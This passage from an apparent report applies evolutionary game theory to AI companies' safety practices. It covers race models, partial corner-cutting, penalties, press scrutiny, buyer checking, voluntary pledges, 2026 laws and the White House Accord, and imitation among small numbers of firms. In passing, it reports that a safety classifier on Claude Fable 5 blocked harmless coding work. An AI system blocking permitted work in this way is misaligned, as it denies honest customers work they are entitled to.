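The race model assumes that a careless firm bears the loss from its own setback. OpenAI's two-week pause after the Hugging Face breach fits this assumption, but Hugging Face bore part of the damage. Only the harm to the careless firm counts towards p_r. Suppose carelessness causes an accident 80% of the time, but the firm responsible bears only half the loss. Its average payoff is then the same as if it had a 40% chance of losing everything, which moves the industry from the compliance zone to the dilemma zone.

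In the extreme case, a disaster harms every firm equally. It then drops out of the replicator equation, because the payoff gap stays the same. Tan (2025) reaches a similar result in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* for firms that calculate instead of copying. Two rivals there decide when to deploy a powerful AI system, and the winner takes nearly everything. The loss from a catastrophe appears in both firms' payoffs whoever deploys first, so it cancels out of the decision. The race therefore does not slow when the potential catastrophe is worse, though it can slow if the firm responsible has to pay for the damage.

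Fudenberg and Koh (2026) reach a more hopeful conclusion in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. In their model, two firms can change speed at any time while safety research advances steadily in the background. The risk of disaster depends on how far the leading firm has moved beyond what that research can handle, and a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Both firms race when the risk is low, but when it is high, the leader stops to let safety research catch up because its own profits are at stake. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome is possible.

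The two models differ mainly in whether a firm's restraint makes anyone safer. In Tan's model, the rival is about to deploy anyway, so waiting protects no one. In Fudenberg and Koh's, a leader that pauses reduces the danger and can foresee that its rival will also have reason to stop. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) falls between them, since when one lab slows down, its rivals slow only partly in response.

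Firms that only copy successful rivals would not find the cooperative outcome, because it depends on looking ahead. Some firms may be looking ahead. Fudenberg and Koh note that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower development in September 2026 and that the leaders of rival firms soon backed the idea. But firms give up little by endorsing a joint slowdown before anyone has to slow down. Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their progress until they deploy a model, as AI companies often can.

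### Cutting some of the corners

A firm can usually drop part of its safety work and keep the rest. Anthropic, for example, kept testing Claude Opus 4.7 for dangerous abilities but dropped the uplift trials. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide a limited budget between speed and safety. In the model, splitting the same total resources among more firms shifts spending towards speed and makes disaster more likely if one of them reaches the goal. When the market is large enough, firms race even though reaching the goal has a negative expected value for them.

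Allowing partial carelessness also undermines the compliance zone in the original race model. In a short race with a setback risk of 90%, a fully careless firm among careful ones earns only 15 a round, while the others earn 51. If the firm instead skips precautions in half of its rounds, its speed is 1.25 and its setback risk is 45%, so it wins the whole prize and earns about 70. Smaller cuts in precautions are also profitable, since any lead is enough to win. Once others have copied the cut, the next firm can get ahead by cutting slightly more.

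Part of this effect comes from the winner-takes-all rule. If finishing slightly earlier made a firm only slightly more likely to win, as in the contest that *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* uses, small cuts would gain much less. Even so, a payoff table should give partial versions of a practice their own rows, because a practice that looks stable against firms that abandon it may not be stable against firms that only trim it.

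### Safety that takes no time

Researchers on AI training also debate the "safety tax", the loss of general ability that can follow when developers train a model to be safer. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes studies that found such losses, including one in which safer models lost more ability. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reviews mixed evidence and warns against treating the loss as unavoidable. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports a method with only a marginal effect on general ability, and predicts that developers will prefer methods with small drawbacks. All three concern how well a model performs, while s in the race model measures how soon a firm finishes, so we can't infer from a method's safety tax whether it would delay a launch.

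In the race model, it matters a great deal whether precautions only cost money or also slow the firm down. Suppose they still cost 1 a round but no longer affect speed. Careful and careless firms then tie for the prize, and before any setback a careless firm earns 52 a round against a careful firm's 51. A setback risk of 2% makes precautions more profitable, whatever other firms do. If skipping precautions makes a firm even 1% faster, the upper threshold jumps to 67%. The threshold would still rise, but by less, in a market that also rewards second place.

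A modeller should therefore check whether a practice delays launch before estimating its cost. System cards and safety frameworks don't have to delay launch, so their s is close to 1 and a modest private benefit could sustain them. For uplift trials and restricted previews, delays such as OpenAI's 13-day wait with GPT-5.6 probably matter more than the cost of testing.

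## Setting payoffs when customers, the press and governments respond

The race model represents the outside world only as a fixed pool of revenue and a chance of being caught. In reality, customers choose between suppliers, journalists compare them and governments fine them. These reactions often depend on how many firms already follow a practice, so the payoff gap between firms that follow it and firms that don't changes as the practice spreads.

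### Penalties for holdouts and rewards for standing out

Suppose a practice costs a firm 1 a year, in the units of the payoff gap, and outsiders penalise firms that lack it. While few firms have it, hardly anyone notices its absence. As it spreads, buyers start asking about it, reporters name the holdouts, and a court may treat common practice as the standard of reasonable care. If the penalty is 4x, the gap is

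π₁ − π₀ = 4x − 1

This is zero when 25% of firms, or five out of twenty, use the practice, and that share is a tipping point. If the practice starts at 30% of firms, it reaches 90% in about three years, and if it starts at 20%, it falls to 5% in about the same time.

Now suppose that outsiders reward adopters for standing out. The first company to hire an independent auditor may win headlines and cautious customers, while the fifteenth wins neither. If the advantage is 2(1 − x) and the practice costs 1.5, the gap is

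π₁ − π₀ = 2(1 − x) − 1.5

This gap is also zero at 25%, but here the share returns to 25% whether it starts above or below that level, so the practice neither dies out nor becomes universal.

| Adoption share | Gap if outsiders penalise holdouts | Gap if outsiders reward standing out |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.6 | +0.3 |
| 25% | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | +1.0 | −0.5 |
| 90% | +2.6 | −1.3 |

A single count of five adopters fits both models, so telling them apart requires observing what happens after a few more firms adopt.

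The difference matters to a government considering a fine. A fine of 0.5 a year for lacking the practice adds 0.5 to the gap at every share. Where outsiders penalise holdouts, this lowers the tipping point from 25% to 12.5%, and a fine above 1 removes it. Where outsiders reward standing out, a fine of 0.5 raises the lasting share from 25% to 50%, and only a fine of 1.5 or more makes the practice universal. If the government repeals the fine, the practice survives in the first case as long as its share is above 25%, while in the second case its share falls back to 25%.

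### Equations for several groups

In these examples, outsiders react to firms by a fixed rule. Published models of AI governance usually let outsiders adapt too. Each group has its own replicator equation, because developers copy other developers and users copy other users. The groups affect one another only through their payoffs.

*Coordinated Incentives in AI-Generated Misinformation Governance* is a recent example. In it, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) model AI firms that produce either true or false information, users who adopt it or ignore it, and governments that regulate or do not. Let x be the share of firms that produce true information, y the share of users who adopt, and z the share of governments that regulate. The equation for firms is

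dx/dt = x (1 − x) × [y(R + L) + z(F + P) − C]

R is the return from selling true information, and L is the reputation a firm loses when users adopt false information. F is a government reward for honest firms, P is a fine for dishonest ones, and C is the cost of getting things right. The equations for y and z have the same form, with payoff gaps that depend on what the other groups do.

If all users adopt and all governments regulate, honesty is stable for firms only when R + L + F + P exceeds C. In one of the paper's simulations, R and L are 3 each, F is 2, P is 1 and C is 10. The incentives add up to 9 at most, so honesty dies out. Li and colleagues conclude that neither regulation nor market incentives can curb misinformation alone. By their algebra, however, sales and reputation would be enough without government if together they exceeded the cost.

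The equation for governments is the weakest part of such models. A country has one government, which doesn't choose its policy by sampling other governments at random, so z is better read as the chance that the government enforces its rules.

### What checking must cost

Customers can reward safety only if they can tell which products are safe, and finding out takes effort. In *Trust or Check?*, Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026) define trust as checking less often and ask how much effort checking can take before developers exploit that trust.

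In their model, a user deals with one developer for ten rounds. Some users always adopt the product and some never do. Others check whether it is safe, and stop buying if they find it unsafe. Two of the checking strategies save effort by checking only a quarter of the time, one after three safe rounds and the other after three unsafe ones. A sale is worth 4 to the developer. A safe product is worth 4 to the user, while an unsafe one does slight harm (−0.8). Making the product safe costs the developer 0.5 a round.

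A safe developer earns 3.5 a round from any user who buys. With a penalty of 0.1, an unsafe developer earns 3.9 a round from a user who never checks, but an average of only 0.39 from one who does, because that user leaves after the first of ten rounds. If more than about 11% of users check and the rest always buy, a safe developer earns more than an unsafe one, and safe practices can spread across the industry.

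That minority of users who check is hard to sustain. When every developer is safe, checking takes effort and reveals nothing, so users who check do worse than those who don't, and their share shrinks until unsafe products become profitable again. Bashir and colleagues show that a state where all products are safe and every user adopts them without checking is stable only if the penalty for unsafe products exceeds the cost of safety, here 0.5. If a regulator catches one offender in four, the fine has to be more than four times what the firm saves by skipping safety.

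No penalty, however large, guarantees a good outcome. If unsafe products harm users, a market with only unsafe developers and no customers is also stable, because a developer that switched to safe practices would pay for safety and still sell nothing.

With the penalty at 0.1, well below the cost of safety, the simulated outcome depended on the cost of checking:

- When checking was cheap, all developers became safe.
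- At a cost of 0.5 per check, one eighth of what a safe product is worth to the user, developers swung between safe and unsafe.
- At a cost of 1, safety and adoption both collapsed.

The good result at the lowest checking cost may not last, because in the paper's analysis no state in which all developers are safe is stable at that penalty. When the simulated users and developers learned from their own experience instead of copying others, safe development persisted at somewhat higher checking costs.

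All these numbers are assumptions. Nobody has measured what a hospital or a bank spends on checking an AI model, or what it would lose by not checking. The model also assumes that each user pays for its own checks, although one public investigation can serve thousands of customers. Readers of the Future of Life Institute's index, for example, only have to look up a grade. Checking may therefore be cheaper in practice than in the model, at least for what firms publish.

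### What the press can do

Journalists can do the checking for many users at once. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) leaves out governments. In its model, users can adopt everything, adopt nothing, follow a careless outlet that is in effect no better than a coin toss, or pay for a careful one that is right 90% of the time.

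From their payoffs, the gap for safe developers works out as

(2q − 1) × b × m − c

where q is the careful outlet's accuracy, b the developer's revenue from a sale, m the share of users who follow that outlet, and c the cost of safety. Users who ignore the careful outlet drop out, because they treat safe and unsafe developers alike. With q = 0.9, b = 0.4 and c = 0.1, safety pays once 31% of users follow the outlet. If its accuracy falls to 70%, it needs twice as many followers.

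In the simulations, safe development could survive if careful news cost users less than about 0.35 and safety cost developers less than about 0.25. Both limits are high, since a safe product is worth only 0.4 to the user and a sale only 0.4 to the developer. But the share of safe developers never settled at 100%. With news at 0.05 and safety at 0.2, once about 88% of developers are safe, users do better by adopting every product without reading the news. They then stop paying for news, developers cut corners, and users return to the careful outlet.

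The outcome also depended on the starting point. With those costs, an industry in which half the developers were safe at first went through such cycles, while one that started at 45% collapsed into unsafe products that nobody used. When the costs of safety and news were each 0.1, 38.6% of about 1.2 million starting points led to collapse. The printed equations multiply each rate by a factor that isn't in the standard replicator equation, so that percentage may not hold exactly under the standard equation. When Correia da Fonseca and colleagues simulated 100 users and 50 developers who occasionally tried something new, the population regularly recovered from the collapse.

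The press has its own incentives, which Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues (2025), in *Media and responsible AI governance*, add to the model along with regulators. An outlet investigates only if the cost is below

(chance of being wrong without investigating) × (reputation gained when right + reputation lost when wrong)

If guessing is wrong half the time and each of the two reputational stakes is 1, an investigation can cost at most 1 before guessing becomes the better choice. The paper tries costs of 0.5 and 5. At a cost of 5, the two stakes would have to add up to more than 10 for investigating to be better than guessing.

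The outcome also depends on whom the press investigates. If journalists examine developers directly, safe development can be stable without any enforcement, and regulators stop enforcing because enforcement costs money and catches nobody. If journalists examine the regulators instead, safe development with effective regulation is stable when three conditions hold: the outlet's stakes cover its costs, regulators gain more from AI adoption than they spend on enforcement, and the fine exceeds the cost of safety. Balabanova and colleagues acknowledge that there are no clear data yet on the effects of different kinds of regulation, and they offer the model partly as a substitute.

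Press coverage has sometimes changed what AI companies do. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues recall that Google adjusted its AI search answers in 2024 after one of them suggested putting glue on pizza, and that OpenAI dropped contract clauses that stopped departing staff from criticising it after Vox exposed them. Both problems were easy to understand and fix. A missing uplift trial is harder to understand and fix, so coverage of it would probably put less pressure on a firm.

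### Whether buyers pay for safety

We can use the race payoffs to estimate roughly how much customer demand would reverse the advantage of speed. Suppose a fraction d of spending comes from buyers who refuse to deal with careless firms, while the rest divides in proportion to speed, as before. With no prize, setback or detection, a careful firm then earns 4.4d − 1.4 more than a careless firm would against a careless rival, and 2.4d − 1.4 more against a careful one.

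Careless firms take over if buyers who insist on precautions account for less than 32% of spending, and all firms become careful if that share exceeds 58%. Between those figures, careful and careless firms coexist. At 40%, for instance, 45% of firms are careful and serve the buyers who insist on precautions, while the rest sell to everyone else.

There is little direct evidence on the value of d. None of the models above bases its figures for users on sales data. The Transparency Index found that its three most open firms all sell mainly to businesses, as one would expect if business buyers ask for documentation. But three firms are a small sample, and they differ from their rivals in other ways. Demand for documentation is also weaker evidence than a willingness to pay more or wait longer.

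Buyers also have more reason to pay for some kinds of safety than for others. A bank suffers directly if the model it uses leaks customer data or invents figures. It gains almost nothing from a test of whether the model could help someone make a pathogen, because most of that harm would fall on other people. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues model only harms to the user, so their results may not extend to harms to third parties. Some safeguards also make a product worse for honest customers, as when the classifier on Claude Fable 5 blocked harmless coding work. Customer demand is therefore more likely to sustain system cards and reliability tests than tests for dangerous capabilities or staged release, which need some other source of pressure.

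### Punishments, rewards and pledges

Firms can apply some of that pressure themselves. Han and colleagues' 2020 paper on incentives adds two kinds of careful firm to the short race. One kind slows down careless rivals, for instance by reporting them to the authorities or refusing to work with them. The other speeds up careful rivals by sharing knowledge or staff. Both give up some of their own speed to do so.

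Punishment is powerful in this model because winning depends on speed. If a careful firm can bring a careless rival to a halt, even by halting itself too, the risk of a setback needed for careful conduct to win out falls from 78% to 33%, which removes the whole dilemma zone. But punishment that greatly slows the rival and barely slows the punisher also suppresses fast development when the risk is low, where the model counts speed as better for the industry.

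Rewards avoid that problem but are harder to sustain. They lower the threshold only if the recipient gains more than the giver loses. If a firm gives up 1.5 units of speed to add 3 units to a careful rival's speed, the threshold falls from 78% to 44%. But a careful firm that accepts help and gives none always does better than one that gives help, so firms that reward others remain rare.

Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, look for a way to punish only where it is useful. In their model, two firms can agree before the race to take precautions. A firm that signs and then cuts corners is punished with a loss of speed, while a firm that declines can cut corners unpunished. At intermediate risk, the most successful signatories take precautions only if their rival also signs. Refusing the pledge gives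 a firm no head start over such a rival, which then skips precautions too.

When the risk is low, firms in the simulations mostly decline the pledge and race. At intermediate risk they mostly sign, keep their word and punish those who don't, and at high risk they are careful without a pledge. When punishing slows the punisher as much as the offender, some firms sign and cheat. A public institution can punish offenders instead, but it achieves less in the dilemma zone if its sanctions are weak. Han and colleagues therefore conclude that voluntary pledges need sanctions to work, and the pledge that the twenty firms made at or after Seoul has none.

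### The laws and the Accord

Governments have begun to attach penalties to several of these practices.

| Measure | Timing | Main duties | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report serious incidents | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Due in force in January 2027 | Similar, with incidents reported within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
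| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Fines possible since August 2026 | Assess and reduce severe risks | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| White House Accord | Signed September 2026 | Internal controls, audits and board oversight | None |

The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives firms one voluntary way to comply with the AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it, Meta refused, and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. Firms that refuse to sign must still comply with the Act, unlike in Han and colleagues' model, where a firm that doesn't take the pledge escapes punishment.

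Whether penalties exceed the cost of safety depends on the practice. A firm with revenue of $20 billion a year takes in $1 million in under half an hour. A fine of that size could still exceed the cost of writing and publishing a document, particularly if bad publicity comes with it, but it is tiny next to the cost of delaying a major product. The EU's maximum fine is far larger, at 3% of turnover, or about eleven days of a firm's total sales. A fine near that maximum could outweigh the cost of delaying one model by two weeks, which is usually less than two weeks of total sales because customers keep paying for older models. But a firm will discount the fine by the chance that the Commission imposes it.

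Losing access to a market can cost a firm more than a fine. The US government's order in June 2026 kept Claude Fable 5 offline for almost three weeks, and the EU can also restrict a model or have it withdrawn. The threat of losing market access probably adds more to the payoff gap for staged release and danger tests than the state laws do.

The White House Accord, which President Trump and six companies signed on 29 September 2026, relies on neither fines nor withdrawal. It is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The vice president presented it as a sign that the administration would rather work with AI companies than regulate them, Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

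The Accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Faisal (2026) notes in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that the companies face no penalty for missing the deadline. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that dates for control standards and board reviews follow in January.

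The six companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. All six are among the twenty Seoul signatories, if xAI's signature counts for SpaceX. If all six meet the deadline, at least 30% of the signatories will have an outside safety auditor. In the invented example with a tipping point at 25%, that would be just enough for the practice to spread by itself. If auditors mainly help a firm to stand out, the share would fall again unless government pressure continued.

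The models suggest two reasons for doubt. Because there is no formal penalty, a firm can sign the Accord, hire a lenient auditor and keep moving as fast as before, like the cheats in the pledge model. The audits also make checking easier for customers only if the findings become public. But firms that ignore the Accord may still face a penalty. The White House is considering whether to make it binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, and the companies have seen what an order can do to a rival's product. Nobody outside the government can say how large that implied threat is.

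### Changing every firm's payoff at once

The laws and the Accord change payoffs from outside the industry. In 2026, several heads of AI companies proposed to change them jointly. A firm that delays its models by two months loses customers to its rivals, unless they all delay by two months too. A shared delay, like a shared disaster, doesn't change the difference between firms' payoffs, so a common slowdown like the one Dario Amodei called for in September would remove the main disadvantage of being careful.

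It would also tempt firms to leave. In the short race with a setback risk of 60%, the first firm to leave earns 61 a round instead of 51, so a sanction has to take away about 16% of its expected payoff to deter it. At a risk of 40%, the firm earns 91 and the sanction has to take away 44%. A fine of 3% of one year's turnover would be far too small if the prize were as large as the model assumes. The sanction could be much smaller in a market that also rewards the runners-up.

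Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, describes the other proposals of that period:

- Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a standards body that would test advanced models before deployment. Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, had proposed one in July, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority.
- Amodei wanted outside evaluators to work inside AI companies with access like that of employees. OpenAI backed a bill in the House of Representatives, the FRONTIER Act, that would require embedded evaluators.
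- Elon Musk suggested that the leading American companies and three or four Chinese ones test each other's models before release.

All of these would make checking cheaper or more reliable, but they differ in what happens to a firm that fails. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers can't change companies' behaviour by themselves. Firms would also have to fix the faults the testers found. In *Trust or Check?* terms, better testing lowers the cost of monitoring but does not change the penalty.

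Hassabis's model, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, comes closest to supplying both. It is a private body, but American brokerages that deal with the public generally have to belong to it, and it can fine or expel them. An AI standards body with compulsory membership and the power to block a release could make carelessness unprofitable for every member. A voluntary body would depend on customers, insurers or governments to penalise firms that left.

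Membership also matters because a delay cancels out of the payoff gap only among the firms that share it. If six American companies slow down and a capable competitor elsewhere does not, they lose customers to it just as a lone careful firm would. Of these proposals, only Musk's expressly included Chinese developers, whose open-weight models would be the obvious alternative for customers who didn't want to wait.

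## Allowing for a small number of firms

The replicator equation describes a very large population, but frontier AI has about a dozen firms. With so few firms, chance also affects which practices spread, so a higher payoff makes a practice more likely to spread but doesn't guarantee it.

### Copying by one firm at a time

Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco (2006), in *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation*, treat copying as a series of single decisions. At each step, one firm looks at another, chosen at random, and copies its practice with probability

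p = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (rival's payoff − own payoff)))

This is the Fermi rule, which comes from statistical physics. The parameter β is the imitation strength. At β = 0, a firm ignores payoffs and copies its rival half the time. When β is very large, it always copies a more successful rival and never a less successful one.

Let D be an adopter's payoff minus that of a firm without the practice. If βD = −0.1, the practice slightly lowers a firm's payoff. A firm without it that looks at an adopter takes it up 47.5% of the time, while an adopter that looks at a firm without it drops it 52.5% of the time. Only the product βD affects these probabilities, so a value of β means little without the payoffs that go with it. *Fixation times in evolutionary games under weak selection* (2008) notes that multiplying every payoff by some number has the same effect as multiplying β by it.

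Traulsen and colleagues also give an approximation that separates the effect of the gap from that of luck. Suppose half the firms follow this slightly costly practice. In the time each firm takes to review the practice once, the gap lowers the share of firms following it by about one percentage point on average. Luck typically moves that share up or down by 14 points among twelve firms and by 5 among a hundred. As the number of firms grows, luck averages out and, for small β, the approximation reduces to the replicator equation.

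### The chance of taking over

If firms do nothing but copy one another, eventually either all of them follow the practice or none do. The fixation probability is the chance that a practice begun by one firm ends up with all of them. For Z firms and a constant gap, it is

(1 − exp(−βD)) / (1 − exp(−ZβD))

The number of adopters changes by one whenever a firm copies a rival whose practice differs from its own, and a fall is exp(−βD) times as likely as a rise. The chance that a practice spreads from one firm to all Z is therefore the chance that a gambler who starts with one coin, and bets one at a time at these slightly unfair odds, reaches Z coins before losing everything. If k firms start with the practice, −kβD replaces −βD in the numerator. If the gap is zero, the chance is k/Z.

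| Starting point | 12 firms | 100 firms |
|---|---|---|
| One firm, slightly costly practice (βD = −0.1) | 4.5% | 0.0005% |
| One firm, neutral practice | 8.3% | 1% |
| One firm, slightly profitable practice (βD = +0.1) | 13.6% | 9.5% |
| Half the firms, slightly costly practice | 35% | 0.7% |

A practice with a slight disadvantage is about one two-thousandth as likely as a neutral one to become universal among a hundred firms, but about half as likely among twelve. If ten such practices were tried among twelve firms, each started by a single firm, the chance that at least one became universal would be 37%.

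These figures suggest that competition won't necessarily eliminate a costly safety norm or spread a profitable one. A slightly profitable practice begun by one of twelve firms dies out 86% of the time. Even after all twelve firms adopt a costly norm, there is a 13.6% chance that the rest will follow if one firm drops it.

With larger costs, the usual prediction holds again. At βD = −1, the chance that the practice spreads to all twelve firms falls to about 0.001%. Model cards could plausibly spread through the industry by luck because they cost little, but this is much less likely for staged releases that lose a firm many customers.

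Spreading by chance is also slow. If twelve firms each review their choice of practice twice a year, a neutral practice that starts at one firm and eventually spreads to all twelve takes about ten years on average to do so. New laws and new kinds of models will probably have changed the payoffs long before then.

Tipping points are less sharp in a small industry. In the earlier example of system cards, with a threshold of eight firms out of twenty, the replicator equation predicts that all firms will eventually adopt the cards if nine start with them, and that none will if seven do. Under the Fermi rule with β = 1, all firms end up adopting the cards 55% of the time from nine adopters and 37% of the time from seven. Raising β to 10 widens the gap, with probabilities of 70% and 17%.

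In a finite population, one of two coexisting behaviours always disappears eventually, even when the replicator equation predicts that both will last for ever. Traulsen and colleagues simulated such a case, with twenty players in a game where each behaviour has a higher payoff when it is rare. Traulsen and Hauert point out that the time until one behaviour disappears can be extremely long, since it grows exponentially with both the number of players and the imitation strength. A forecast that 60% of firms will keep a practice is therefore safer if the firms respond strongly to payoffs.

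### What simulations of 100 firms leave out

The race model's published results come mostly from populations of 100 simulated firms, and Han and colleagues usually set β at 0.1. In the short race, where the prize dominates, payoffs differ by tens of units, so firms almost always copy a rival that earns more. For example, a firm that earns 30 less than its rival copies it 95% of the time.

The next table applies the Fermi rule to that race at a setback risk of 60%. At that risk, the industry would earn more if every firm took precautions, but the practice of skipping them spreads. The table assumes that a firm very occasionally switches practice at random, so the industry alternates between all careful and all careless. Each figure is the share of time that all firms are careful.

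| Imitation strength (β) | 12 firms | 100 firms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Almost 0% | Almost 0% |
| 0.01 | 7% | Almost 0% |
| 0.001 | 44% | 12% |

The number of firms therefore makes no practical difference at the usual setting, but it does matter when imitation is weak. Han and colleagues tried all three values of β with 100 firms and found the same zones of risk each time. But the zones only show which conduct is more common, and the table shows how much its lead can vary.

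A small industry also raises the upper threshold slightly, from a setback risk of 78% to about 80% for twelve firms, because a firm can't race against itself. If the twelve are evenly split, a careful firm has five careful rivals and six careless ones, while a careless firm has six careful rivals to beat.

Nobody has measured β for AI companies. The closest evidence is the online race experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han. Their reference simulation used β = 2, but β = 0.01 fitted people's choices best. Payoffs in that experiment differed by tens of units, so the result points towards the weaker settings in the table. Companies may respond more consistently than people playing online for a few pounds, since they have more money at stake and more time to decide.

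The rate of random change matters too. The same best fit had players choose a strategy at random 5% of the time. Han and colleagues instead assume that random changes are so rare that each one either takes over or dies out before the next, which they describe as a computational convenience. With twelve firms each making two reviews a year, a 5% rate would mean about one random choice a year. Since a takeover can last a decade, many random choices would occur before it finished.

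When random change is frequent, the industry seldom reaches full or zero adoption, and a practice that has died out can return. In Fernández Domingos and Han's simulations, higher rates of random change made the four strategies more equally common. Frequent random change can also alter which practice is most common. In *Mutation-selection equilibrium in games with multiple strategies*, Antal, Traulsen and colleagues (2008) studied weak imitation and found that the condition for a strategy to be more common than average differs depending on whether random changes are rare or frequent. Forecasts for three or more versions of a safety framework should therefore test several rates of random change.

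### When some firms have more influence

So far every firm has been equally likely to copy every other. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2022) put the race on networks, where firms compete with and copy only those they are linked to. On a grid, where every firm has the same number of neighbours, the results hardly changed. On networks of 1,000 firms in which most had a few links and a handful had very many, careless conduct became much less common at intermediate risk in the short race.

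They then made some firms permanently careful, starting with the best connected. In the short race, converting these hubs reduced careless conduct sharply, and converting less connected firms added less. In the long race, where sales matter more than the distant prize, making only the largest hub permanently careful, which is 0.1% of all firms, was usually enough to make the whole population careful.

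There are reasons to doubt that this applies to AI companies. A firm's payoff in these simulations is the sum over all its links, so a hub can win a separate prize against each of its neighbours. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divided payoffs by the number of links, most of the benefit disappeared. A large AI company sells in more markets than a small one, but it can't win the same market once for every rival. The influence of hubs could also harm the industry. In the long race, the uneven networks sometimes made careless conduct more common even where the industry would have earned more by being careful. A permanently careful hub suppressed risk-taking that would have benefited the industry.

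All these simulations used β = 1, which makes copying nearly automatic when payoffs are this large. Permanently careful firms had little effect at that setting when any firm could copy any other, but Cimpeanu and colleagues suggest that they would matter more if imitation were much weaker. A calculation for a small industry supports this. If one of twelve firms never drops a slightly disadvantageous practice (βD = −0.1), the practice can't die out, and chance alone makes it universal after about 23 years on average.

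### One leader whom everyone watches

A simpler network, in which eleven firms watch only one leader, may be closer to the AI industry. The leader watches either all of them or nobody. For each case, the table gives the chance that a slightly costly practice (βD = −0.1) spreads to every firm.

| Who watches whom | Begun by the leader | Begun by one of the others |
|---|---|---|
| All twelve firms watch one another | 4.5% | 4.5% |
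| The others watch the leader, who watches them | 45% | 3.8% |
| The others watch the leader, who watches nobody | 100% | 0% |

In the last case, the practice's payoff affects how fast it spreads but not whether it does. EvoLudo's *Evolutionary graph theory* gives the general rule that, in networks with a single source of this kind, a practice that starts at a random firm takes over with probability 1/N whatever its payoff, where N is the number of firms.

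EvoLudo also describes a hub with links in both directions as the simplest amplifier, a network that makes good practices more likely to take over and bad ones less likely. The second row of the table shows the opposite effect under the Fermi rule. A slightly costly practice begun by a random firm takes over 7.3% of the time, closer to the neutral 8.3% than to the 4.5% in an industry without a leader. *Transient amplifiers of selection and reducers of fixation for death-Birth updating* (2019) explains that a network's effect depends on the copying rule as well as the links, so the two results don't conflict. A modeller who borrows a result about influential firms therefore needs to check which rule produced it.

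Anthropic comes closest to this role in the adoption record. It was the first firm to publish a safety framework and the first to restrict a flagship model in 2026. OpenAI was second in both cases. Two cases are too few to show that rivals watch Anthropic more than one another, particularly since the government requested OpenAI's first restriction. If the industry has such a leader, that firm can also end a practice. In the two-way network, a slightly costly practice that all twelve firms follow has a 55% chance of disappearing if the leader drops it, compared with 13.6% in an industry without a leader.

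### Clusters of firms

AI companies may also copy mainly within groups. Chinese developers share more customers and regulators with one another than with American developers, and a firm that publishes its model weights can learn little from how a rival restricts access to a closed model.

If twelve firms are split into two clusters of six, a firm that starts the same slightly costly practice has a 12.8% chance of converting its own cluster. This is higher than the chance of converting twelve unclustered firms, because luck matters more in a smaller group. If firms occasionally look at those in the other cluster, the practice then has a 35% chance of spreading through that cluster before the first one gives it up. The chance of converting all twelve firms is therefore 4.5%, the same as without clusters.

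Clusters of this kind change how long the industry stays divided. If each firm reviews the practice twice a year and looks at the other cluster in one review out of twenty, a split between six adopters and six non-adopters lasts roughly ten years. An observer during that decade might conclude that the practice suits only one group of firms, although the payoffs are identical.

Payoffs probably differ between real clusters, since a Californian law or an American business customer puts more pressure on some firms than on others. Each cluster could then settle on its own practice and keep it. For example, DeepSeek is the only one of the nine leading Chinese developers with a safety framework. If the nine copied only one another, its framework would have a 7% chance of spreading to all of them at βD = −0.1, 11% if neutral, and 16% at βD = +0.1. Even a framework with a slight payoff advantage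 would probably disappear from the group unless a regulator or a large customer asked for it.

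## Allowing for practices that change as they are copied

The replicator equation assumes that firms copy a practice exactly, but they rarely do. One firm may copy the outline of a rival's safety framework and leave out the demanding parts. Another may publish a strict framework and loosen it at the next revision. To account for such hollow adoption, the equation needs a term for the requirements that firms drop or weaken.

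### Adding a loss rate

Let x be the share of firms that follow the practice in full, and D the payoff gap between them and the rest. Let m be the loss rate, the rate per year at which full adopters drop the substance. Then

dx/dt = x (1 − x) D − m x

The first term is copying, as before. The second removes full adopters at a steady rate. The two balance when (1 − x)D = m, so the share settles at

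x = 1 − m/D

if D is larger than m, and at zero otherwise. Epidemiologists use the same equation for an infection that people can catch again after recovering.

With D = 0.5 and m = 0.2, the share of firms following the full practice settles at 60%, or twelve of twenty, though all twenty may still publish the document. In the next table, D stays at 0.5 and every firm starts out following the practice in full.

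| Loss rate (m) | Full practice after 4 years | Full practice in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 83% | 80% |
| 0.2 | 68% | 60% |
| 0.4 | 43% | 20% |
| 0.6 | 25% | 0% |

Losses also slow a practice that is still spreading. At D = 0.5, a practice takes about four years to spread from 5% to 30% of firms without losses, and eight years with a loss rate of 0.2.

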